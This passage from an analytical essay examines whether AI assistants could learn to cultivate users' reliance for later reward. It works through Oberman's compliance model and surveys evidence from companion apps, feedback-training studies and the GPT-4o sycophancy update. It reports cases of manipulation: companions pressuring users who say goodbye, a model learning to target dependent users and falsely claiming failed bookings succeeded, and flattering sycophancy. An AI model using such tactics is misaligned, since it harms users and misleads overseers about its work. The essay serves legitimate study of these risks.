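Reliance could weaken both protections. Someone who checks less and asks fewer other people may be more open to both accidental and deliberate influence. If so, a system that is free to build reliance could make a person's preferences less stable. The guarantee about incentives would still hold but would protect her less. So far, the evidence for this argument is weaker than the theory, because the writing experiments didn't compare reliant people with others.

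### An illustration of an underestimated shift

The 2022 method has a different weakness, because it has to predict changes in preference before it can penalise them. Here is a deliberately simple illustration, with invented numbers. Let reliance run from 0 to 1, and suppose that an assistant's influence on a user's preferences grows in proportion to it:

true shift in preferences = 0.5 × reliance

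A developer collects data when the assistant is new, everyone's reliance is 0.1, and the true shift in preferences is 0.05. The developer's user model doesn't include reliance, so it keeps predicting a shift of 0.05 for everyone. The prediction is correct at first and becomes less accurate as reliance grows.

| Reliance | True shift | Predicted shift | Share of the true shift that the penalty counts |
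|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | All |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | One third |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | One sixth |

At a reliance of 0.6, the penalty counts only one sixth of the change. Making the penalty six times as large would give the right total at that level. But the penalty would still be the same at every level of reliance, so the assistant would face no extra penalty for raising reliance from 0.1 to 0.6.

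Adding reliance to the model might not solve the problem either. If everyone in the data has a reliance of 0.1, the developer can't tell whether the shift grows with reliance or is 0.05 regardless of reliance. The developer needs data from people who rely on the assistant to different degrees, and some assurance that those people don't also differ in other ways that affect the shift. A model that uses each user's whole history, like the one in the 2022 paper, might learn the pattern from such data even without a variable called reliance.

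Carroll and colleagues recognise that their network has to make predictions for histories unlike any in its training data, and they hope that real data from many different recommenders would make this easier. Their results include an underestimate, though reliance didn't cause it. They trained an unpenalised recommender on simulated data from the learned model. The true gap between its scores under current preferences and under the random baseline was about 8.2, but the learned model estimated it at about 5.0.

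That error mattered little, because the model still correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. An underestimate matters less if a larger true shift still produces a larger predicted one. In the invented case, the prediction doesn't change as the true shift grows, so the model can't distinguish an assistant that builds reliance from one that doesn't.

A developer might not notice the error from the system's performance either. Lankireddy and colleagues analysed a recommender that assumes people's preferences are fixed, even though its recommendations change them. Under certain conditions, it still learns what the population likes. A system can therefore recommend what people want while its user model is wrong about why they want it.

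A path-specific objective avoids this problem if the designer freezes preferences at their current value, because it then doesn't depend on a prediction of how far they will shift. Its guarantee would hold whether the true multiplier was 0.5 or 5. But it counts none of the resulting shift, whereas the faulty penalty counts a sixth of it.

### Why the modellers left it out

Farquhar and colleagues treated reliance as neutral partly for moral reasons. A news service that people return to because it is good has done nothing wrong, and a rule against earning their loyalty would seem odd. They say that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question, and they don't claim that their answer for the simulation fits every system. Some people would go further and argue that growing reliance isn't a change in preference.

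A system also needs something to optimise. The path-specific method leaves part of the world out of the calculation, and the more the designer leaves out, the less incentive the system has to be useful. A designer could treat reliance as delicate too, but a recommender would then lose its incentive to bring readers back by serving them well. The 2024 framework has a similar problem because its strictest objectives often permit only inaction.

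Measurement is another obstacle. Preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues had to assume a rule that connects them to choices. They expect real people to change in more complicated ways than their simulated users, and modelling those changes might require much more, and more varied, data. Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states are hard to observe and that it is unclear how to divide the real world into separate causes and effects. To include reliance, a modeller would have to measure things like unaided skill and the habit of checking, which click records don't contain.

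The papers were also written for narrower purposes than explaining fully how people change. Krueger and colleagues call their simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality" and built it to show that a change in the training method can expose a hidden incentive. Carroll and colleagues use the examples in their 2024 paper to prove that certain failures are possible. For those purposes, an extra variable would have made the models harder to follow without changing the main result.

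These reasons are more convincing for news recommenders than for assistants. Someone who visits a news site more often doesn't usually lose a skill, and can read another site tomorrow. Ruth's reliance includes lost practice, fewer people to ask and less checking, and the simulated readers' loyalty represents none of these. A designer who applied the same classification to her assistant would treat them all as signs of good service.

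## When does it pay an optimiser to build reliance?

A designer who counts Ruth's reliance on her assistant as a sign of good service leaves the assistant free to build it. The assistant has a reason to do so only if more reliance would raise its reward. Training can reinforce this behaviour only if the reward covers a long enough period to include the gain.

### Planners and learners

An optimiser can be a planner or a learner. A planner uses a model of the user to predict the result of each possible action, then picks the action with the best predicted result. A learner tries actions on real users, and training strengthens whichever ones earned the most reward.

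The assistant can either explain the cause of Ruth's spreadsheet error or repair the file each month. If it plans using a user model in which reliance doesn't affect her visits or ratings, it predicts the same future either way and has no reason to keep her dependent. It may still repair the file because she would like that slightly better today, and her reliance may grow as a by-product.

A planner gains from building reliance if its model links reliance to return visits and those visits earn reward. Such rewards exist in practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal objective for a recommender as whether each user returns and stays active within a set time, with later visits discounted. An assistant with that objective would repair the file. If its user model doesn't link reliance to preferences, it won't count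 any resulting change in Ruth's tastes.

A learner can come to build reliance without a model of the user. Even if the designers left reliance out of their own user model, Ruth's extra visits still add to the reward. Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to change simulated users' preferences because this raised its reward. The users became more polarised when they saw opposing political views. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The simulation tested changes in political opinion, not reliance.

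A penalty on preference change could even push a learner towards building users' reliance, if it reduced the reward from direct persuasion but missed changes caused by reliance.

### Oberman's model

In August 2026, Oberman published a model of whether an optimiser gains enough from building reliance to justify the effort. In the model, an AI adviser talks to one person over many rounds. Her compliance, ε, is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway.

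In each round the adviser sends one of two messages. A plain answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is engaging or flattering, and slightly less useful. Compliance then changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is the cultivation rate, which is 0 for a plain answer, and δ is the share of compliance that fades each round. The factor (1 − ε) is the room left for growth, so a cultivating message adds less the more compliant the person already is. If the adviser cultivated in every round, compliance would settle at η / (η + δ).

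The adviser's reward is the person's approval in each round:

approval = quality of the message + α × ε

The number α is how much more a fully compliant person approves of the same message than someone who ignores advice does. A cultivating message is lower in quality than a plain answer by an amount *c*.

Cultivation is therefore an investment. It costs *c* once and raises approval in every later round until the added compliance fades. Oberman proves that it never pays if the adviser's discount factor, γ, is at or below this patience threshold:

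γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Above the threshold, at least the first cultivating message pays for itself. Each further one earns less, because there is less room for growth. If compliance doesn't fade, the adviser does best by cultivating from the start and stopping for good once compliance reaches this level:

stopping level = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

If compliance does fade, there is no such simple formula. In the cases Oberman computed, the adviser either raised compliance again whenever it fell below some level or kept cultivating it forever.

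### The worked example

In Oberman's main example α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01 and nothing fades. The patience threshold is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.909.

The optimiser loses 0.1 by sending the first cultivating message and gains 0.01 in approval in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, all the later rounds together count as much as 9 undiscounted rounds, so the total gain is 0.09, slightly less than the loss. At 0.95 they count as much as 19 rounds, so the gain is 0.19, which exceeds the loss.

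With a discount factor of 0.95, the adviser stops cultivating reliance when compliance reaches 1 − (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.95), or about 0.474. Starting from no compliance, this takes 64 cultivating messages, since 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ is also about 0.474. If a round is one working day, that is about three months. From then on the adviser gives only plain answers, but compliance stays where it is. Cultivating reliance in this way raises the adviser's discounted approval by about 6%, from 20 to 21.2.

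The person in the example has a hard task that she values and an easy alternative. Left alone, she would always do the hard task, but both kinds of message recommend the easy one. By the end she does the easy task in 47% of rounds, though her own preference hasn't changed. The adviser's reward doesn't depend on which task she does. The adviser gains influence over her choice only because her compliance raises the approval it receives, so a system can acquire influence this way without having any use for it.

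The length of the relationship matters as well as patience. Suppose that compliance returns to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, the first message has 14 later rounds in which to pay off, and earns 0.097. In a session of 16 rounds it earns 0.102, which is just more than it costs. Cultivation therefore pays in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. The same equations give the best course for longer sessions:

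| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Compliance they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 34 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.42 |
| No end | 64 | 0.47 |

The switch at 16 rounds is sharp, but its effect is small. In a session of that length, the adviser sends one cultivating message and gains 0.002 in approval. Substantial reliance develops only in sessions several times as long.

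With these numbers, the result of a developer's trial would depend on its length. Constant cultivation gets less approval per round than plain answers for the first 11 rounds, and its total doesn't overtake theirs until the 23rd. A developer who kept the higher-scoring style, without needing to know why it scored better, would choose plain answers after two working weeks but the style that builds reliance after two months.

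### Does approval rise with reliance?

The result depends on α, whose value Oberman assumes. If α is 0, the threshold rises to 1 and no adviser ever cultivates reliance. The example sets α to 1, which is large. At that value, a plain answer earns an approval of 1 from someone who ignores advice and 2 from someone who always follows it. Real ratings often have little room to rise that much, since many users are already satisfied.

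A smaller effect could be enough to make cultivation worthwhile for a more patient system. With the example's other numbers unchanged, cultivation is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.95 only if α is above about 0.53, but at 0.99 it is worthwhile if α is above about 0.10.

There is little evidence on whether α is positive, and some of it suggests that it isn't. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's ratings of the warm chatbots fell while their sadness at parting rose. If a system had been rewarded according to those ratings, its reward would have fallen as attachment grew. The thumbs-up figures from Sharma and colleagues come from single conversations, so they can't show whether earlier reliance had raised the ratings.

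A person who wants the assistant more while liking it less could come back more often and rate it lower. Cultivating her attachment would then increase an optimiser's reward if that reward were based on visits, but not if it were based on ratings.

Across users, ratings and visits are somewhat correlated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that when the share of heart emojis in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active after 14 days were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts each user sent on the first day. This shows that early approval predicts return, but not that reliance produces later approval, which the model requires.

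### How far ahead does the reward reach?

The other condition is that the optimiser gives weight to future rewards. Training for approval in brief interactions, which Kirk and colleagues describe as typical, may not meet it. If the reward covers only one exchange, the discount factor is effectively 0, and the optimiser can't gain by giving up any reward now to cultivate reliance.

Oberman counts an assistant's memory and the length of its relationships among the things that set the discount factor. A long relationship gives reliance time to produce rewards, but a system has no incentive to use that time unless its training or planning credits it with those later rewards. An assistant that remembers Ruth for ten years could still have been trained on single answers.

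A system that optimises only its immediate reward can still act as though it were optimising for later ones, if the immediate reward contains a forecast of them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* trains a reward model on past heart reactions, which the researchers value partly because those reactions predict that users will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* also replaces the ideal objective with a proxy, built from what users do after seeing an item. If people who will come to depend on the service tend to react in a recognisable way, training on such a proxy could favour whatever produces that reaction. Selection among many learners can have a similar effect, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

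### What else moves compliance?

In Oberman's model, only cultivating messages raise compliance, and the quality of the advice has no effect. This suits a worst-case analysis, but it doesn't match how people behave. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work in which reliance depended strongly on both a model's accuracy and a user's history with it. In *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user of AI assistants is about 80% confident that successful delegation leads to more delegation and that good advice drives this loop. That is one person's judgement about their own habits, but it describes Ruth's year well.

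If plain answers also build compliance, the adviser benefits only from the extra compliance that cultivation builds. Suppose that in the worked example a plain answer builds compliance at a rate of 0.005, half the rate of a cultivating message. At a discount factor of 0.95, choosing the cultivating message first would then add 0.087 in later approval, less than the 0.1 lost by sending it. The adviser would therefore always answer plainly, but the person's compliance would still reach 0.47, after about 128 rounds instead of 64.

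The incentive to cultivate reliance can also disappear if compliance fades. Oberman assumes no fading while the relationship continues. If compliance faded by 5% a round, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, and an adviser at 0.95 would never cultivate reliance. At 10% or more, no adviser would cultivate it, however patient. How quickly compliance fades in someone who uses an assistant every day seems to be unknown, and it could determine whether the incentive exists.

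The person in the model also makes no choices, whereas real users respond to their own interests as well as to the assistant. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses meant to encourage participants to work independently. Reliance on the AI's advice was 0.505 without a bonus, 0.130 with a fixed bonus, and 0.199 with one that varied with the value of human input in each task. If Ruth had a strong reason to write her own letters, her assistant would find it harder to make her dependent.

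Finally, one number represents all compliance. Oberman grants that real compliance varies by subject and habit, and calls the single number a caricature. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that whether people were willing to use an AI adviser, and which one they chose, varied with the task and with whether the AI would be consulted, draft something or act. Ruth might follow 90% of the assistant's suggestions about wording and 10% of those about leases. An adviser that earns approval for letters would then have a reason to build compliance about letters, but would gain influence over the lease only if Ruth's trust carried over to that subject.

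Because the model represents reliance as a single number, it also can't separate the part of reliance that raises approval from the part that gives influence. Ruth's fondness for the assistant may raise her ratings, while her trust in its competence determines whether she follows its advice. An optimiser might then cultivate her fondness and gain little influence over what she does.

### The comparison with switching costs

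Economists have studied a similar investment. A bank may offer students free accounts at a loss because most of them won't bother to switch when it starts to charge. In work from 1987, Paul Klemperer describes how firms with such customers can either invest in market share with low prices or profit from their existing customers with high ones. Oberman points out that the adviser he describes faces the same trade-off. The approval it gives up is like the discount, and the compliance it gains is like the captive customers.

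However, the bank's customers can see the new charges once it starts to benefit from their reliance. Oberman's adviser benefits by going back to its most helpful answers, which now earn more approval, so the person notices an improvement, if anything.

Klemperer's firms compete harder to win customers when they know that captive customers will be profitable later, so customers may receive some of that later profit in advance. Oberman's model has only one adviser, so it leaves out this competition. If Ruth could easily try another assistant, an assistant that gave her slightly worse answers to build reliance might lose her before it benefited from that reliance. Competition would protect her less if she initially preferred the messages that built reliance.

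In the switching-cost models, a firm's incentive to invest rises smoothly with its patience, and Oberman notes that no critical value separates firms that invest from firms that don't. His own threshold seems to arise partly because his adviser, unlike a bank that can cut its fees by a penny, must either send a message that gives up the full 0.1 or not cultivate at all. Suppose instead that the adviser could cultivate at a fifth of full strength, building a fifth as much compliance and giving up only 0.004, because mild flattery hardly reduces an answer's usefulness. At a discount factor of 0.8, well below the threshold, that message would earn 0.008. A real system that can vary its tone by degrees may therefore have some incentive, though a weak one, to cultivate reliance at almost any level of patience.

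In Becker and Murphy's 1988 model of addiction, consumers plan their own consumption, and those who care little about the future are more likely to form a harmful habit. When the adviser does the planning instead, the danger of harmful reliance grows with the weight the adviser gives to the future.

### Adding changing preferences

Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, so his model can't show by itself that an optimiser would shift preferences through reliance. It would need a second variable to track those preferences. Huang and Vishnoi have already analysed skill and delegation as a linked pair, so a model with two changing variables is manageable, although no adviser in their model gains from either.

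The simplest addition would be a taste for the easy task, from 0 to 1, that grows when the person follows advice to do it:

next taste = taste + κ × ε × (1 − taste)

Here κ measures how strongly following the advice changes what she likes. Multiplying by compliance assumes that advice changes tastes only when people act on it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly assumes that a recommendation pulls a user's opinion towards itself only if the user clicks on it.

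Limited experimental evidence suggests that trust strengthens a system's influence on people's preferences. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people heard songs along with a system's prediction of whether they would like them, then rated each song from 1 to 9. The predictions shifted their ratings, and predictions of dislike lowered them more when people trusted the system. But people rated each song just after hearing it, so the ratings are weak evidence about lasting tastes.

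If κ is 0.02, an invented value, and the adviser follows its best course from the worked example, the person's taste for the easy task rises from 0 to about 0.28 by the time the adviser stops cultivating reliance after 64 rounds. It reaches about 0.61 after another 64 rounds of plain answers. More than half of the change comes after cultivation ends, because compliance remains high and the adviser still recommends the easy task. Anyone checking the later messages would find only plain, helpful answers. Without any cultivation, compliance and the taste for the easy task would both have stayed at 0.

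The change in users' taste does not affect the adviser's reward, so it is a side effect, and the adviser cultivates reliance exactly as much as before. If people who had come to like the easy task also gave higher ratings, each message that cultivated reliance would raise the adviser's reward in a second way, and a less patient adviser would also benefit from cultivating it. A penalty for changing users' taste could discourage cultivation, but only if the designer's model linked the change to messages sent months earlier.

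A usable model would need more than this one equation. Someone would have to measure κ and find out whether tastes drift back when advice stops and whether new tastes in turn make people more compliant. Kanwal and Tran's layers suggest that one number for taste would not be enough, since Ruth's wish for company in the evening could change in weeks while her values stayed the same. The modeller would also need a new way to measure harm, because Oberman measures how much of what a person originally wanted she can still achieve, and that standard becomes disputable once her wants have changed.

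The closest existing model is in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that simulates people whose values respond to their friends, their surroundings and a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps updating an estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. Because the estimate is always slightly out of date, the assistant slows people's adaptation when the world around them changes. With one user and steady change, the paper's default settings leave the user twice as far behind the world as they would be without the assistant's pull.

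People in this model use the assistant more when its picture of them seems accurate. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which a user and an assistant agree closely while both diverge from reality, so the user has no reason to stop using the assistant. Sycophancy makes the trap worse by hiding any disagreement.

That links use to values, but it leaves out two parts of the worry about cultivated reliance. Tomašev and colleagues write a general equation in which the assistant's pull depends on how likely the person is to use it, but they then hold usage constant, so the pull has a fixed strength. Their assistant also earns no reward for being used, so it gains nothing from the trap. Joining the two models would mean letting the pull grow with compliance and rewarding the adviser for approval or visits. A search found no work that does this, which is unsurprising because Oberman's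 paper is only two months old.

A combined model might not show the kind of change developers are looking for. Oberman's adviser directs people towards something new, while the assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations keeps them close to what they used to value. If a developer compared those users' values with their starting preferences, the assistant would look safer as reliance grew, because their values would move less. To detect the influence, the developer would have to compare the users' values with what they would have become without the assistant.

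## Have trained systems been seen to build reliance?

Oberman's adviser is hypothetical, but hundreds of millions of people already use assistants and companion chatbots, and some of these systems behave in ways that could make people rely on them more. Such behaviour can have three sources. A company may design it deliberately, for example by instructing a companion chatbot to act hurt when a user leaves. Training on immediate approval may produce it as a side effect, because people like flattery. Or training may favour it because reliant users lead to more reward later. The system cultivates reliance in the strict sense only in this last case.

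There is good evidence that companion apps put emotional pressure on users, and that training on approval can produce flattery and manipulation. No published study appears to show a deployed assistant building reliance to gain influence later.

A chatbot's behaviour alone rarely shows what caused it. A chatbot that asks a user to stay a little longer might be following a written instruction, imitating clingy characters in fiction, or repeating behaviour that was rewarded in training. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what the training reward measured and over what period.

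### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular companion apps do when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

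Five of the six apps used emotional pressure. It appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, and the average across these five was 37.4%. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used emotional pressure.

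To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a standard goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five kinds of pressure taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

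| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
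| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people in the conversation longer, but the extra minute or so is poor evidence of reliance. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five, while enjoyment explained neither. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people were just being polite.

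The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to need an existing bond. The cruder tactics might reduce reliance over a longer period, because people who read them were much more likely to say they would quit the app. The hint did not have this effect, which gives a company that tracks both short-term and long-term use a reason to keep it. Nobody followed up to see whether participants would have come back the next day.

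De Freitas and colleagues attribute the pattern to design. The companies earn money from engagement, and the pressure appears after only four exchanges, before any relationship could form. Flourish showed no such pressure, which fits this explanation, though it is only one app. But who introduced the behaviour can't be determined from the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters. A language model playing a jealous boyfriend may produce a jealous farewell even if no one at the company asked for one. The audit is therefore evidence that the companies chose either to add the pressure or to leave it in, but it provides no evidence that a system learned to apply the pressure for the sake of later reward.

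### Training on simulated approval

Training can also produce manipulation that nobody designed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in simulation, with models that are now old. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of ratings, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

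In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user didn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

Few real users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers ran versions in which only a small share of users did. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the text for everyone else implied independence. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise the others properly. It also learned to target them when the text didn't describe them as gullible.

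The model used signs of dependence to find people whose approval it could win by harmful means, but it had not made anyone dependent. If Ruth's messages showed how much she relied on her assistant, and users who wrote like her tended to reward agreement, she could get worse advice than a more independent user who asked the same question.

One setting did involve a delayed payoff. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead and later give higher ratings. But the ratings came within the same two-turn conversation and depended on the user's good experience, not on reliance. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

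They also tried training over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve. Their experiments are evidence about short-term approval and don't establish what a longer horizon would add.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of making a booking. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

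Studies of real people support parts of this result. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers. Cheng and colleagues later found that people were more inclined to return to an AI that took their side. But when Sharma and colleagues used a preference model to select answers, choosing those with high scores did little to increase or reduce disempowering replies. Training on feedback doesn't always lead to manipulation, and much depends on whose feedback it is and what else the reward contains.

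### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

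In its fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The assistant's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". By this account, training on immediate approval caused the sycophancy, and any extra reliance was a side effect.

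Journalists found that return visits also played a part in OpenAI's choice of which ChatGPT version to release. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the company was paying close attention to how many people came back each day or week. It tested a handful of versions on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the version that OpenAI later released and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version felt off. OpenAI says it went ahead because people who tried it had responded well.

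So return visits probably influenced which version the public got. Such selection can favour reliance even if each training step optimises only for immediate results, as it favoured changes in readers' interests in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. But this was one choice among a few versions, and people may return to a model because it is useful or pleasant. It isn't clear from the accounts whether the returning users had become dependent on the model or followed its advice more readily.

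OpenAI still wanted users to come back. A spokesperson told the journalists that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer and safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI also promised in its first statement to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when it collects feedback. A reward that covers months should discourage flattery that people tire of. But by Oberman's reasoning, it also gives reliance more time to increase the reward, so it could create an incentive to build reliance.

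### Users who fought for a model

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and the company soon restored the old one for paying users. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users, so the true number may have been several times higher.

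The protesters described different kinds of reliance. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% expressed a practical dependence on it, such as a business built around it. About 6% expressed both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts roughly 57,000 posts by theme. Nearly 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI, so part of the anger was about losing a choice. These shares don't apply to users in general, because the data include only people who cared enough to post.

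De Freitas reviews a comparison of Reddit posts about the switch to GPT-5 with posts about an earlier change, when Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. The Replika posts contained more sadness and more talk of total loss. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for the earlier version. The difference between the two reactions would be expected if a product sold for companionship creates stronger bonds than a general assistant.

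*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Something like this happened when users' protests brought GPT-4o back for about six months. OpenAI also says users' feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In Emerson's terms, the company depended on these customers too, and they used that dependence to influence it.

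Users' reliance gave GPT-4o influence, but that isn't evidence that the model had learned to seek it. The protest came after training, and there is no sign that training rewarded the model for staying in service. The effect on later models may matter more. If a developer responds to attached users by making each new model warmer, it selects for attachment from one generation to the next, even though each change looks like a response to what customers want.

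### What developers and benchmarks measure

When OpenAI released the April update, it was researching emotional reliance but did not test for it before releases. Its first study of users' attachment was the month-long trial with MIT. MIT Media Lab reports that people who were prone to attachment, or who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects, though this is only a correlation.

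Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users they mention. They also report that when an MIT lab tested GPT-5 in simulated mental health crises, the model did much better than its predecessor but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

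Estimates like these depend heavily on what counts as reliance. Sharma and colleagues instructed their grading model to look for distress or dysfunction when the assistant was unavailable, and not to confuse heavy use with dependence. Someone who consulted Claude every day but also saw friends and a therapist would get a low grade. Nguyen and colleagues counted a wider range of behaviours in 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. The 63.2% hardly conflicts with OpenAI's 0.15%, because it covers any sign of overreliance among volunteers who use companion apps, while OpenAI's figure covers marked attachment among all ChatGPT users.

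Unlike these studies, which measure what users do, a benchmark can test the model's behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) put ten leading models through 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each and used another model to judge the results. Its 809 measures include whether a model guides a student's reasoning or does the work for the student. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harm. Experts checked a sample of the judgments, and in 83.3% of cases most of them agreed with the judge.

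The 53.1% figure covers dependence along with other matters such as physical safety, privacy and legal rights, and the simulated users had goals meant to draw out bad behaviour, so it does not show that models encourage dependence nearly half the time. Six turns are also too few to reveal a habit that takes months to form. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking reliance across a conversation and checking the results of advice days or weeks later.

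A benchmark of this kind also cannot identify why a model behaves as it does. An assistant that repairs Ruth's spreadsheet every month without explaining the fault would fail a test of whether it teaches. The result would be the same if its developer had wanted quick service, if raters had preferred short answers, or if training had rewarded the assistant when users came back.

### Rewards for coming back

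A system is most likely to learn to build reliance if its training rewards return visits. Developers of recommender systems have come closest to training this way, but *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* rewards only a proxy for return visits. Sparr trained recommenders on a simulated social network, some with rewards designed to make users' politics more extreme. He recorded how many users left the network, but the recommenders earned their reward from clicks. He says his thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation happens now.

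People also return to a service that has improved, so higher retention alone would not show that a system had cultivated reliance. To show that, a study would have to find that the system gives up some immediate reward to make people more reliant, and that it stops doing so when their later visits or ratings no longer count toward its reward in training. To show influence as well, the study would have to find that the people who became more reliant then followed the system's suggestions more often. No study of a deployed assistant described here tests for all three.

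A developer could run such a test by training two copies of the same assistant, rewarding one for each conversation separately and the other for a user's ratings and visits over three months, and assigning new users to them at random. If the second copy explained less, earned slightly lower ratings in the first few weeks, and left its users less able to work alone and more willing to accept bad suggestions, that would be strong evidence for the policy that Oberman describes. Outsiders can't easily run this test on a commercial product, because they don't know what its training rewarded or over what period. The absence of a published case is therefore only weak evidence that no assistant has learned this policy.

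## When is growing reliance harmless?

People can rely on an assistant more each month without being harmed by it. They also rely on doctors, maps and friends, and most would be worse off if they stopped. A man who has seen the same doctor for twenty years questions her advice less than he once did, would be upset if she retired, and couldn't treat himself, yet few people would say that she had harmed him.

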